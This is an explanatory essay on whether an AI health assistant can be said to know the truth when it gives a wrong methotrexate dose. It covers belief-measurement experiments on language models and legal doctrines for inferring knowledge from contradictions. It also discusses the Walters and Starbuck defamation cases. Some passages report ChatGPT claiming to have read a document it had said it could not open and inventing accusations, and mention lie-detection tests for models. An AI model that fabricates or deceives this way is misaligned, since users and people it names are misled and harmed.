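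Rearranging the formula shows how one belief produces both answers. Divide the odds of the belief by the odds of the threshold, and the odds of a yes are that ratio raised to the power β. The belief has odds of 3 to 7 and the nurse's threshold has odds of 1 to 9, so the ratio is about 3.9. If β is 3, the assistant says yes to the nurse 98% of the time. The clerk's threshold has even odds, so the ratio is 3/7 and the assistant says yes to the clerk only 7% of the time. If β were 1, the figures would be 79% and 30%, so the same belief would produce much less predictable answers.

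A model can also contradict itself in a way that its instructions do not explain. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that assigns an event a 60% probability but rejects a bet on it at 2 to 1. Such a bet is worth taking, on average, whenever the probability is above one third. The same belief may still explain both responses if the model requires a higher probability to bet than the payoffs justify. Some of the weaker models did this regularly, which Smolin and Wilder note could reflect risk aversion, a common trait in people. Such effects had largely disappeared in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared in detail.

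### How well one number predicts the rest

To test the predictions, Smolin and Wilder inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often they correctly ordered two cases in which the model had responded differently. Guessing would score 0.5. Predictions for the most capable models scored roughly 0.8–0.95 and accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in those models' answers.

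Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions tended to follow the inferred belief, but weakly and with a lot of noise. The gap widened when Smolin and Wilder predicted answers in a domain, or to a style of question, that they had not used to fit the formula. Those predictions remained accurate for the best models.

For these models, asking directly for a probability also gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. This helps the lawyer because it suggests that a plain question can be a good measure of what a capable model believes, at least in the context where it is asked.

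Smolin and Wilder also tried giving each case two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model kept one belief for estimating and another for deciding, as a fragmented believer might, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made no detectable difference for any of the nine models. The weaker models' inconsistent answers therefore seem to have come from noise rather than from two separate beliefs. But all 16 prompts presented the same facts in much the same way and included an instruction to reason before answering, so the test would not have detected a second belief that comes into play only after a long chat about daily medicines.

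Good predictions do not prove that a model believes anything in the human sense. A published risk formula for kidney disease, combined with a few rules about when to screen and when to bet, would pass this test easily. Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs. In *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, DeVita makes a related objection to interpretationism, that it attributes mental states to artificial systems too freely.

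The philosopher David Chalmers avoids the dispute by using the word *quasi-belief* for whatever we can interpret as a belief from a system's behavior. In a passage that Congdon (2025) quotes in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Chalmers admits that even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of an apartment has quasi-beliefs. The experiment shows that capable models have quasi-beliefs precise enough to be useful. The lawyer's premise 5, that holding available information amounts to knowing, still needs an argument that a quasi-belief is enough for knowledge.

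### Settled facts and reasons to mislead

The dosing schedule of methotrexate is a settled fact, not an uncertain judgement about a particular patient. If the assistant believes to degree 0.99 that the schedule is weekly, and the question has an even threshold and a β of 3, the odds that it answers "weekly" are nearly a million to one. A different threshold can explain why a forecaster with a 30% belief says yes to one person and no to another, but it can hardly explain why a system this sure of "weekly" told the user "once a day". Something else must have been different in the user's conversation.

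The belief may have been different there, or the assistant may have held the same belief and said the opposite. The formula cannot describe the second possibility. Smolin and Wilder's prompts gave the models no reason to mislead anyone, and a positive β rules out a speaker who becomes more likely to say "daily" the more strongly it believes "weekly". Allowing a negative β would not be enough to tell the two possibilities apart, because a weak belief in "weekly" with a positive β can produce the same answer as a strong one with a negative β. That also requires other answers from the same context, such as how many tablets the patient needs for four weeks.

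Smolin and Wilder suggest that their results support tests of lying such as MASK, which assume that models have beliefs one can elicit. The results do support that assumption, but they have no bearing on whether the belief stays the same once a prompt puts the model under pressure.

A single number may also be too little to describe a belief during a conversation. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), researchers led models to the same answer by different routes, such as showing them a series of outcomes or telling them a rate, and then added new evidence. The models' later answers could differ widely. With one question, no evidence moved a model from the rate it had been told, while with another question the same rate counted for as much as 54 observations. Two copies of the health assistant could both start by saying "weekly", and the same mistaken remark from a patient might change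 only one copy's answer.

### Beliefs that form during reasoning

Some of a model's beliefs must come from its weights, which all conversations share. Others can form within a conversation, even without new information from the user. Smolin and Wilder tested this by making copies of a conversation partway through. They asked a model to reason about a case, such as how likely a certain player was to be a werewolf, without asking it for a number. They collected five separate pieces of reasoning for each case and asked for a probability five times after each one. With 30 cases in each domain, this produced 750 answers per model and domain.

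This experiment used two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. About half of the variation among answers to the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before them, though this share does not show how far apart the answers were. In a longer version with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, answers given after one piece usually still helped to predict answers given after another. Answers given after the same piece were generally better predictors, sometimes by a wide margin.

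Smolin and Wilder conclude that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of a single conversation from those of the model. The model's answers about a well-known drug's schedule should vary less across conversations than its guesses about a werewolf, because it can recall the schedule without working anything out. But if the assistant's reasoning happened to turn to cancer regimens in the user's conversation, it could have concluded "daily" only in that conversation.

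### Weights, conversation or persona

According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Chalmers, like Goldstein and Lederman, rejects the model's weights as the believer, though they are the simplest candidate. The same weights can produce the persona of a careful doctor in one conversation and that of a conspiracy theorist in another, so no single set of beliefs and desires predicts everything they do. Chalmers adds that the weights don't change during a conversation, whereas whatever we are talking to seems to.

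Goldstein and Lederman instead attribute beliefs to individual instances, meaning the model as it runs in a particular conversation. Several computers may process one conversation, but this need not mean that there is more than one believer. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison to an Amazon shopping cart, which is a single cart even though machines around the world maintain it.

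The case is harder when a product switches models partway through a conversation, as some do to save money or to handle a difficult question. Chalmers holds that we are still talking to the same thing, which he calls a *thread*, because each new model takes over the conversation so far. Beckmann and Butlin count two minds in such a conversation, because the new model cannot use the internal states that the first model built up as it processed the text. Those states affect later words. In one experiment they describe, Claude had already chosen "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line that would end with it. A different model would have to process the transcript itself and build its own states, and might end the line with "habit" instead. If the company's software switched models just before the assistant said "once a day", then on their view even a correct answer earlier in the same transcript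 would have come from a different believer.

Congdon doubts that any of these units is stable enough. In principle, one could alternate between two models word by word and probably still get a coherent reply. Congdon also argues that if a single instruction can reverse what a model seems to believe, the apparent belief is a prediction that depends heavily on context, and calling it a psychological state doesn't help.

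Beckmann and Butlin respond to such reversals by considering *personas*, stable characters with recognisable beliefs, values and traits, such as the helpful assistant. They cite research in which narrow training, for example on insecure code, made a model behave maliciously on unrelated subjects, which suggests that the training had brought out a whole character. They also ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, after a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious. When they asked who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" ten times out of ten. They then kept the text the same but shifted the internal states stored from its earlier replies towards the assistant character, and it called itself a language model all ten times.

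If the believer is a persona, it could exist only within one conversation, with a new believer beginning whenever the character changes. Or it could be the machinery that produces a character wherever the model adopts it, in which case one helpful assistant takes part in millions of conversations at once. Beckmann and Butlin leave both views open, along with a third, that each conversation has one believer throughout, even if the character changes. The view that one persona spans many conversations depends on personas having real boundaries, and the evidence for that is still limited.

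### A contradiction or a disagreement

If the same weights and the same assistant persona were at work in both conversations, the candidates give the lawyer different results:

| Who believes | Did the same believer answer the user and the lawyer? | What the two answers are |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes | One believer's contradiction |
| The conversation | No | Statements by two believers who disagree |
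| The persona, within one conversation | No | Statements by two believers who disagree |
| The persona, across conversations | Yes | One believer's contradiction, possibly from different beliefs |

The lawyer would probably prefer to attribute the belief to the weights. But the weights took part in every conversation, so they also gave every wrong answer, and "once a day" becomes part of the evidence about what they believe. Attributing beliefs to single conversations makes each believer more consistent, but then the lawyer's answers came from a different believer than the answers in other conversations.

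The lawyer could compromise by attributing the belief to the persona across conversations, because the same assistant speaks to everyone. But showing that the same speaker gave both answers would not establish premise 4, that the right schedule was available when the assistant made the disputed statement. Beckmann and Butlin accept that such an assistant could believe something in one conversation and its opposite in another if two users had told it different things, and they compare this to a person who holds different beliefs at different times.

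The lawyer's transcripts remain useful evidence even if a different believer produced them. If two pharmacists trained at the same school from the same textbook, and one knows that methotrexate is a weekly drug, the other probably does too, although neither has contradicted herself if their answers differ. Conversations that run on the same weights have much more in common than two pharmacists do. An expert can get closer still by rerunning the user's transcript on the same model, which reproduces almost exactly the internal states it had the first time. The expert can learn nearly the same things about those states whether the rerun restores the original believer or creates a duplicate.

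An expert could measure how much the lawyer's transcripts reveal about the user's conversation, the way Smolin and Wilder compared different pieces of reasoning. The expert would predict how the assistant counts tablets in copies of the user's conversation, first from its other answers in the same copy and then from its answers to the lawyer. If the second set of predictions is nearly as accurate as the first, the company gains little by insisting that a different speaker produced the lawyer's transcripts. If the second set is inaccurate, those transcripts are poor evidence of what the assistant believed when it answered the user, whoever the speaker was.

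## How the law infers knowledge from contradictory statements

Courts often have to decide what people knew when they spoke, even though philosophers disagree about what a belief is. Sometimes the only evidence is what the speaker said at another time. American law has several doctrines for such cases, all developed for human speakers. Under most of them, a contradiction proves less than the lawyer in the methotrexate case needs.

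### Two sworn statements that cannot both be true

Suppose a pharmacist tells a federal grand jury that he checked a methotrexate label, then testifies at trial that he never saw it. One of the two statements must be false, but the prosecutor may not know which.

Under the ordinary perjury statute, the prosecutor has to prove that a particular statement was false, and the uncorroborated word of one witness isn't enough, as the U.S. Department of Justice explains in *Comparison Of Perjury Statutes*. Section 1623 of the U.S. Code, *False declarations before grand jury or court*, which Congress added in 1970, removes both requirements. If someone made two contradictory statements under oath in federal proceedings, and both mattered to the case and fall within the time limit for prosecution, the contradiction itself proves that one of them was false. According to the department's *Perjury Cases*,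 the jurors don't have to agree on which one.

The contradiction proves only that at least one declaration was false. The crime still requires making a false declaration *knowingly*, and subsection (c) provides a defence for anyone who believed each declaration was true when they made it. If the pharmacist misremembered before the grand jury, then looked at the pharmacy's records and changed his account, he contradicted himself under oath without committing this crime. Congress did not assume that someone who holds a belief on one day also held it on another. Premise 4 of the lawyer's argument likewise concerns what was available to the speaker when the false statement was made.

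Appeals courts also require the two statements to conflict so directly that if either is true, the other must be false. The Eleventh Circuit applied this test in *United States of America v. Allen Caprice Stoudemire* (2011) and upheld two convictions. In April 2010, Stoudemire pleaded guilty to growing marijuana and admitted under oath that he had grown the plants at his house and carried pistols in connection with them. In August he asked to withdraw the plea and swore that he had not known the plants were there. He argued on appeal that the prosecutor needed to ask identical questions at both hearings. The judges disagreed because his answers took opposite positions on the same subject.

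However, the jury had more evidence than the contradiction. When asked about his April answers, Stoudemire replied, "That was a lie." He was also talking about his own recent conduct, and people are seldom honestly mistaken about whether they have been growing marijuana. Someone who gives two different dosing schedules for a drug could much more easily be sincere both times, because people learn, forget and mix up such facts.

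Section 1623 also treats some contradictions as a reason not to prosecute. A witness who admits a falsehood in the same continuous proceeding can escape prosecution if the admission comes early enough. This encourages witnesses to correct themselves, which they would be less willing to do if every correction became proof of an earlier lie.

### A witness's earlier statement

Most contradictions in court never lead to a perjury charge, but opposing lawyers still use them. Suppose a delivery driver told an inspector that the label on the bottle read "daily", but testifies at trial that it read "weekly". The patient's lawyer could use the earlier statement to suggest that the driver is an unreliable witness, which lawyers call *impeachment*. The lawyer might also want to use it to prove that the label read "daily".

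That second use runs into the rule against *hearsay*, which generally bars out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(1)(A) used to exempt a witness's inconsistent statements only if the witness had made them under penalty of perjury at a trial, hearing, deposition or other proceeding. The driver's remark to the inspector would not have qualified. If asked, the judge would have told the jurors that they could use the remark as a reason to doubt the driver, but not as evidence of what the label said. Schiltz (2024), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, noted that judges were giving such instructions in virtually all trials and that lay jurors found them hard to understand.

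The Supreme Court has adopted an amendment that removes the oath requirement. Chief Justice Roberts (2026) sent it to Congress on April 8. It will take effect on December 1, 2026, unless Congress passes a law to stop it, and will apply to pending cases where that is just and practicable. Under the new text, the driver's remark to the inspector can serve as proof of what the label said, although the judge may still exclude it if, for example, it would unfairly prejudice the jury.

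Furman's later *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2025) gives the reasoning. The usual objection to hearsay is that nobody can cross-examine the person who made the statement, but here the driver is in the courtroom, under oath, and jurors can watch him deny the earlier remark or try to explain it away. The old rule also mostly helped prosecutors, whose witnesses often testify before a grand jury and then change their story at trial. NACDL, an association of criminal defence lawyers, described a further imbalance in its submission, *Amendments to Evidence Rules Proposed for Comment* (2025). Prosecutors could use a witness's earlier consistent statements as proof, while the defence could generally use inconsistent ones only to attack credibility.

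The committee approved the change by eight votes to one. Colin Miller, a law professor who objected, warned that a jury could convict a defendant solely on a statement that the witness no longer stands by. The committee replied in its note that the rule governs only whether jurors may hear the statement, not whether it is enough to win a case. This is correct but only partly addresses Miller's concern, since jurors may still give a vivid earlier statement more weight than it deserves.

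Either way, the amendment helps prove what was on the label, but it does little to prove what the driver knew. He may have lied to the inspector or in court, or he may have honestly misread the label. Jurors have to choose among these explanations using whatever else they learn about him.

### Employers who change their reasons

In employment cases, a false explanation can be evidence of a hidden motive. A worker who sues for discrimination first presents basic facts that suggest it, such as belonging to a protected group, being qualified for the job, and being dismissed. The employer then has to give a lawful reason for the dismissal. The worker can respond that this reason is a *pretext*, a false reason that hides the real one.

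The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000). Roger Reeves was 57 when Sanderson dismissed him, supposedly for errors in attendance records. Reeves had evidence that the records were accurate, and a jury found that the company had discriminated by age. An appeals court overturned the verdict, reasoning that disproving the company's explanation did not show that age was the real reason. The Supreme Court unanimously restored the verdict. It held that basic facts suggesting discrimination, together with sufficient evidence that the employer's explanation is false, may allow a jury to find discrimination.

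Part of O'Connor's reasoning was that the employer is in the best position to give the actual reason for its decision. If it gives a false one, a jury may reasonably suspect that the true one was unlawful. But the Court did not make this inference automatic. The employer can still win without a jury's verdict if, for example, the record conclusively shows some other lawful reason.

A change of story can show that an explanation is false, and courts pay close attention to why the story changed. *An Employer Told Two Different Stories About One Firing*, a lawyer's post on the blog The Employer Handbook, describes a meat processing company that dismissed a 59-year-old sales manager. The company told the federal agency that handles discrimination complaints that the sole reason was the manager's refusal to relocate in 2019, which would have made the complaint too late. It later told the court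 that the reason was a 2021 staff reduction. A magistrate judge recommended letting the claim proceed, but a district judge still had to adopt or reject that recommendation.

The company gave two accounts of the dismissal, and each supported the legal argument it was making at the time. A muddled memory could produce two accounts, but it would be quite a coincidence if each one helped the company where it was given. The pharmacist's errors followed the same pattern, since the labels were wrong only for customers who paid by the tablet.

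Other employers have won despite changing their explanations. The law firm Reinhart's *Saud v. DePaul University* describes a 2025 case in which a university gave one reason when it dismissed a teacher and another in a deposition months later. The Seventh Circuit held that this was not enough to show pretext. But that year the same court revived an age discrimination claim against a manufacturer that had given inconsistent reasons for a worker's performance plan (Lally, 2025, *Inconsistent Reasons Provided for Performance Plan Suggest Pretext*). The Employer Handbook's *Shifting Reasons and Skipped Steps* describes an Eleventh Circuit case about three long-serving construction workers, which the employer won. The employer had added reasons over time, but they were consistent with its earlier ones, and according to the article, what mattered was what the decision-maker believed at the time.

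An employee may lose even when the employer's stated reason looks plainly false. In *Owens v. Circassia Pharmaceuticals* (2022), the Fifth Circuit accepted that Grace Owens had substantial evidence against her former employer's explanation, but she lost because she had almost no evidence that the real reason was discrimination or retaliation. These decisions are hard to reconcile fully, but in all of them the courts distinguish between disproving an explanation and proving what it was meant to hide.

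### False explanations from suspects

O'Connor supported the inference in *Reeves* with an older principle from criminal law, that jurors may treat a party's dishonesty about an important fact as evidence of guilt. The Supreme Court had accepted the principle for murder defendants in *Wilson v. United States* (1896). Lawyers call such lies *false exculpatory statements* because the speaker tells them to avoid blame.

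In *Wright v. West* (1992), police had found goods from a recent burglary in a man's home, and he gave the jury a muddled account of buying them. Three justices, in the lead opinion, reasoned that the jurors were entitled to disbelieve him and also to count what they took to be perjury as evidence against him. An innocent man would normally have no need to invent a seller, so inventing one suggests that the defendant knew where the goods came from.

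The principle applies only after the jury has decided that the suspect was lying. California's standard jury instruction on false statements allows jurors to treat a false statement about the crime as a sign that the defendant was aware of guilt if the defendant knew it was false or meant to mislead. Such a statement cannot prove guilt by itself. Using this doctrine to show that a speaker knew a statement was false would assume what is in dispute.

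Jurors can usually tell a lie from a mistake because suspects tend to be questioned about things they would know and might have reason to lie about. If a man tells detectives that he spent last night in another city, but a camera recorded him outside the burgled house, he could hardly have been mistaken about where he was, and he had an obvious reason to lie. If he instead gave the wrong year for the purchase of his television, the detectives wouldn't suspect him of lying.

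Innocent suspects may also lie. A married suspect may invent an alibi to hide an affair, and a frightened one may deny having known the victim. A jury would be right that these suspects knowingly lied, but wrong to infer from the lie that they committed the crime.

### What executives tell investors and one another

Securities law is the closest human parallel to the lawyer's argument, because the dispute there is often whether the speaker knew that a statement was false. To win a securities fraud claim under the main federal rule, investors have to prove scienter, which means an intent to deceive or, in the appeals courts, a sufficiently serious kind of recklessness. Since 1995, investors in private lawsuits have had to state facts in their complaint that support a *strong* inference of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court explained that this inference must be at least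 as compelling as any innocent explanation of the same facts.

Suppose the chief executive of a pharmacy chain tells investors in June that its labels have caused no serious dosing errors, but an internal report from May lists 40 patients who took a weekly medicine every day. If the executive had read the report before speaking, the contradiction is strong evidence of scienter, because the executive is unlikely to have forgotten 40 injured patients within a month.

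In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), investors accused executives of the clothing company AnnTaylor of describing its inventory as under control while old, overvalued stock filled its warehouses. The Second Circuit allowed the case to continue, explaining that investors can support a claim of recklessness by showing that executives knew facts, or had access to information, that contradicted their public statements. But investors who rely on access must identify the specific reports or statements that contained the information.

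In securities cases, access to a report helps to prove recklessness because an executive has a duty to look at reports about the business before speaking about it. Access doesn't prove that the executive knew what an unread report said. An executive who never opened the May report may have been reckless, but did not learn about the 40 patients from it. The lawyer in the methotrexate case might point to transcripts showing that the right schedule was accessible to the assistant in other conversations, but by the same reasoning, that access alone would not prove knowledge.

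The order of events matters just as much. If the internal report were dated August, it would show that the June statement was false, but not that anyone realised it in June. Judges reject this way of proving scienter as "fraud by hindsight". The lawyer asked all the neutral questions after the assistant had answered the user. But a model whose weights have not changed cannot have learned the schedule in between, the way an executive could have learned of the errors in July.

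A financial motive strengthens the inference, for instance if the chief executive sold a large holding of shares the day after speaking. Under *Tellabs*, motive is relevant but not essential, so a sufficiently clear internal warning can be enough without one.

### What has to connect the statements

These doctrines make sense only if something connects the two statements in the speaker's mind. Courts seldom discuss this connection because it is so ordinary in people.

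| Evidence | What connects the statements | Part played by motive |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory sworn declarations | One person made both and knew the facts each time | Not required, though it can help to show knowledge |
| A witness's earlier statement | The same witness is in court to explain the change | Suggests why the witness changed the account |
| An employer's shifting reasons | The employer knows why it made the decision | It is what the worker is trying to prove |
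| A suspect's false explanation | The suspect remembers the events | A wish to avoid blame makes a lie more likely than a mistake |
| Internal and public statements by executives | The speaker knew of the internal information when speaking publicly | Helpful but not required |

One continuing speaker must be responsible for both statements, or at least for the knowledge behind them. Companies already strain this assumption. A human resources officer may write the dismissal letter while a manager gives evidence months later, and each may sincerely report a different part of what happened. (Whose knowledge counts as the company's is a separate problem in law.)

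The inference also depends on memory. The internal report in May counts against the chief executive in June because we expect people to remember alarming news for a month. The case would be far weaker if the executive had read the figures only once, 15 years earlier. Courts accept that witnesses forget, but they still expect a witness to notice when asked to say the opposite of what they have just said.

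The speaker also has to understand both statements well enough to see that they conflict. Someone who cannot read English may sign an English document and then contradict it in Spanish without knowing that the two statements are irreconcilable. The defence in section 1623 would protect such a witness if they believed both declarations.

Motive is the assumption that varies most. It is the central issue in a pretext case, but a perjury case doesn't require it. When there is a motive, it often distinguishes a lie from a mistake better than the contradiction does, as with the meat company's two stories. But proof of motive cannot replace proof of knowledge, since a person with every reason to lie may still be honestly mistaken.

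### Whether liars contradict themselves more often

Psychologists have tested whether liars contradict themselves more than honest people do, using accounts whose truth they could check. They found a much weaker connection than cross-examining lawyers tend to suggest, which makes the doctrines that infer knowledge from contradictions less safe.

Honest memory is unstable even for memorable events. On the morning after the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, Neisser and Harsch had students write down how they had heard the news. About two and a half years later they asked 44 of the students again, and scored the second account against the first on a scale from 0 to 7. *Phantom Flashbulbs* (1992) reports an average score of 2.95. Eleven students scored zero, meaning they were wrong about every major point, and only three had a perfect score. Many were confident in the new version,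 and none had anything to gain by changing the story.

The interval in that study, two and a half years, was long, and a witness who contradicts herself within an hour has less of an excuse. But trials often take place years after the events, so the interval is realistic for a witness.

*Cues to Deception* (DePaulo et al., 2003) combined the results of experiments with 120 separate groups of people. Liars seemed more discrepant and ambivalent than people telling the truth, by 0.34 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen liar would score higher on this measure than a randomly chosen honest person about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Only a few of the experiments measured this, and the measure covered more than changes between interviews.

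Honest people were more likely than liars to correct themselves spontaneously and to admit that they could not remember something, though both can look bad in a witness. Repeated interviews can mislead in the same way. The psychologists Granhag and Strömwall have suggested that a liar prepares a story and tries to repeat it, while an honest person reconstructs the event from memory each time and so drops some details and adds others. An interviewer who treats every change as suspicious may therefore believe the better-rehearsed witness.

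A contradiction on one point is also a poor guide to the rest of a witness's account. In *The Relation Between Consistency and Accuracy of Eyewitness Testimony* (2009), Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell explain that details a witness has contradicted are less likely to be accurate, but that the witness's other details are often about as accurate as those of other witnesses. Some judges still tell jurors that they may reject everything a witness says after finding one deliberate falsehood. That advice applies only if the falsehood was deliberate, which a contradiction alone doesn't establish.

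Inconsistency becomes more useful when an interviewer asks a question the liar has not prepared for. In *Outsmarting the Liars*, Vrij and colleagues (2009) separately interviewed the members of pairs who said they had eaten lunch together. Some pairs had been to the restaurant, while others had only agreed on a story. The lying pairs could match each other's answers to the obvious questions, but had more trouble when asked to describe or draw the restaurant's layout. Comparing partners' answers to these unexpected questions, particularly their drawings, correctly classified up to 80% of the liars and truth tellers. However, the disagreement was between two people, so it showed that they had failed to coordinate their story, not that one speaker had changed their mind.

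Another successful method compares what people say with evidence that the interviewer already has. *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues, 2006) tested it with 82 police trainees, who each interviewed one mock suspect about a wallet missing from a briefcase. Innocent suspects had also handled the briefcase, so fingerprints on it did not prove guilt. Half of the trainees had learned to ask for the suspect's account before revealing such evidence. Guilty suspects were more likely to deny or avoid mentioning that they had touched the briefcase, which innocent suspects had little reason to hide. The trainees who had learned this method judged 85.4% of their suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for the others.

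If those rates were the same for guilty and innocent suspects, a trained interviewer would be about 5.8 times as likely to judge a liar dishonest as to judge an honest person dishonest. For an untrained interviewer, the ratio would be only 1.3. Mock suspects risk much less than real ones, so the exact figures may not apply to police interviews. But the trained interviewers questioned suspects in a way that gave guilty people, and not innocent ones, a reason to contradict the evidence, which made a contradiction informative.

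## Applying the doctrines to an AI system and its developer

The health assistant cannot take an oath, so nobody can cross-examine it or charge it for contradicting itself, as they could a pharmacist under oath. Under the federal rules of evidence, only a person can make the kind of statement that the hearsay rule covers. The lawyer's transcripts therefore resemble product test results, such as a record of how often a brake fails, and are not a witness's earlier statements.

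The user cannot sue the assistant either, because American law does not treat a model as a person. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) mentions a plan by Delaware officials to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. Injured people could then sue such a firm, but a court would still have to decide what it knew. For now the defendant is an ordinary company, and the court asks what its people knew. There may be two companies involved, because the one that offers the health assistant may have licensed the model from a developer.

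### What the human doctrines assume

The doctrines that infer knowledge from contradictory statements assume that one speaker made both. Philosophers disagree about whether the user and the lawyer spoke to the same believer, but a court can avoid that question by treating the company as the speaker, because it offered both conversations to the public under the same product name. Doing so raises another problem, because nobody at the company composed either answer.

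Courts also assume that the speaker remembers the first statement and can see that the second conflicts with it. The assistant had no record of the user's conversation when it answered the lawyer, so its change of answer does not show a willingness to contradict itself knowingly, as a witness's reversal does.

Motive is harder to apply to an AI system. In an ordinary lie, the same person knows the truth and wants to hide it. If the health company earns a commission on tablets, the company has the motive, but the weekly schedule is encoded in the weights of a model that earns nothing. Courts let jurors draw conclusions from an employer's false explanation partly because an employer knows why it dismissed someone. A developer generally can't look up why its model produced "once a day". But people write a model's instructions and choose what its training rewards. If an employee told the assistant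 to favor larger sales, the lawyer can ask that employee what they expected to happen.

### Walters v. OpenAI

The first American lawsuit against an AI developer over an invented accusation ended in May 2025, when Judge Tracie Cason of the Georgia Superior Court ruled for OpenAI. The plaintiff was Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the ChatGPT exchange in detail, and the parts of the judge's order quoted in AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) are consistent with that account.

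On May 3, 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl wanted a summary of a lawsuit that a gun rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation, had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, had the complaint and pasted sections of it into ChatGPT, which summarised them accurately. He then opened a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. ChatGPT replied that it could not access the internet or read documents.

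Riehl entered the same link again, with no other text. This time ChatGPT apologised, said it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit accusing an unnamed treasurer of embezzlement. Riehl asked whether it could read the link. It said yes, and now named the defendant as Mark Walters. When Riehl asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT produced one that described Walters as the foundation's treasurer and chief financial officer, positions he had never held. Riehl asked for news reports about the case, and ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021, some 20 months before the lawsuit. After the head of the foundation confirmed that the story was false, Riehl asked ChatGPT to explain the mismatch. It still described the document as a genuine complaint against Walters.

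One of ChatGPT's two contradictions here is between its accurate summary of the complaint and its false one. This is almost no evidence that it knew the false one was false. ChatGPT had the complaint's text in its context only when it wrote the accurate summary. It could not have learned the text in training either, because its training data ended before the complaint was written. It therefore did not have the correct information when it made the disputed statement.

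The other contradiction is more troubling. Within one conversation, ChatGPT said it could not read the document and then said it had read it, with the first reply still in its context. If a human assistant told you "I can't open that file" and a minute later described its contents, you would conclude that he was knowingly making them up. He would know that he had no basis for the accusation, even if he did not know it was false.

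This exchange helped OpenAI in court because Cason counted ChatGPT's warnings, along with the company's general disclaimers, among the reasons a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. She did not treat the warnings as evidence of what ChatGPT knew, because what mattered was what OpenAI knew.

OpenAI also stressed that Riehl and Walters re-entered the same prompts the next day and could not reproduce the error. That is weak evidence that the error was rare. If the false story had a 30% chance of appearing each time and each man tried once, there would be a 49% chance that neither saw it.

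### Actual malice

Walters was a public figure, so he had to prove *actual malice*. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), this has meant that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, not that the defendant acted out of ill will. Recklessness requires that the defendant was actually aware that the statement was probably false. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard than the one for most civil claims.

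Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could invent facts and released it anyway. Cason held that awareness of possible mistakes was not enough. AEI reports that Walters had to show OpenAI was aware that this specific output was probably false, and that he had no evidence anyone there could have known this. Nobody at OpenAI had written the accusation or seen it before Riehl did. OpenAI argued that a plaintiff must identify particular people in an organisation who had the guilty state of mind. It added in a footnote that a computer's output was highly unlikely ever to meet the standard.

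If the footnote is right, a public figure has almost no remedy for a false statement a chatbot made up until someone at the company learns of it. The plaintiff could prove beyond doubt that the model had the right information and still lose the case.

But the ruling is a limited guide because Walters presented so little evidence. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* points out that Walters conceded he had suffered no actual damages and did not rebut OpenAI's expert. His claim failed even under negligence, which is easier to prove, because he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Cason reasoned that holding a developer liable merely because it knows its model can err would amount to strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

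OpenAI had earlier tried a broader defence. According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), it suggested that ChatGPT's outputs are "probabilistic" and so can never be factual assertions, which would defeat the first premise of the lawyer's argument in every case. The court declined to dismiss the lawsuit at that stage. A newspaper that chose its headlines by lottery would still be making claims about people, so an output can be a factual assertion even if it is produced probabilistically. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* reports Walters' reply that OpenAI offers ChatGPT as a research tool, so users reasonably expect facts. That reply is stronger for a health assistant, whose purpose is to give patients answers they can act on.

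### A chatbot's confession in Starbuck v. Google

The activist Robby Starbuck sued Google in October 2025 over 22 outputs from its AI products, including invented accusations of sexual assault and an invented criminal record. A Delaware judge refused to dismiss the case and allowed Starbuck to rely, for now, on a chatbot's statements about its maker (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*).

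Starbuck's complaint quotes the AI as admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. It also cites the AI's statement that it had given 2,843,917 users false information about him. Google objected that Starbuck wanted the court to believe these admissions but disbelieve everything else the AI said.

At this stage a Delaware judge must accept the plaintiff's factual allegations and let the claim proceed if success is possible, even if it isn't probable. Adams thought it possible that the AI could review its own design and had reported it accurately. She left the question of whether the confessions were reliable for *discovery*, when each side can demand the other's documents and question its staff.

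The confessions should count for very little at trial unless Google's records support them. A model can't recover its training history through introspection, and a chatbot would need access to usage logs to count what it had told other people. Nor does an exact figure show that the chatbot is right. ChatGPT gave Riehl a case number for the lawsuit against Walters that belonged to an unrelated case. A Google spokesman quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land also said that a creative enough user can prompt a chatbot to say something misleading. An expert could test for this by asking the same AI whether Google had engineered a bias against people its executives have never heard of.

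Even if true, a confession of this kind would be evidence of what Google's engineers intended and what people at the company knew. It would not show that the model knew its statements were false.

### Treating the model's information as the company's

Courts ordinarily attribute to an employer what its employees learn in their work, but the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, does not extend this rule to computer programs. It treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent whose knowledge can pass to an employer. It therefore counts against an argument the user's lawyer might make, that the company knew the schedule because its assistant, which does an employee's job, knew it.

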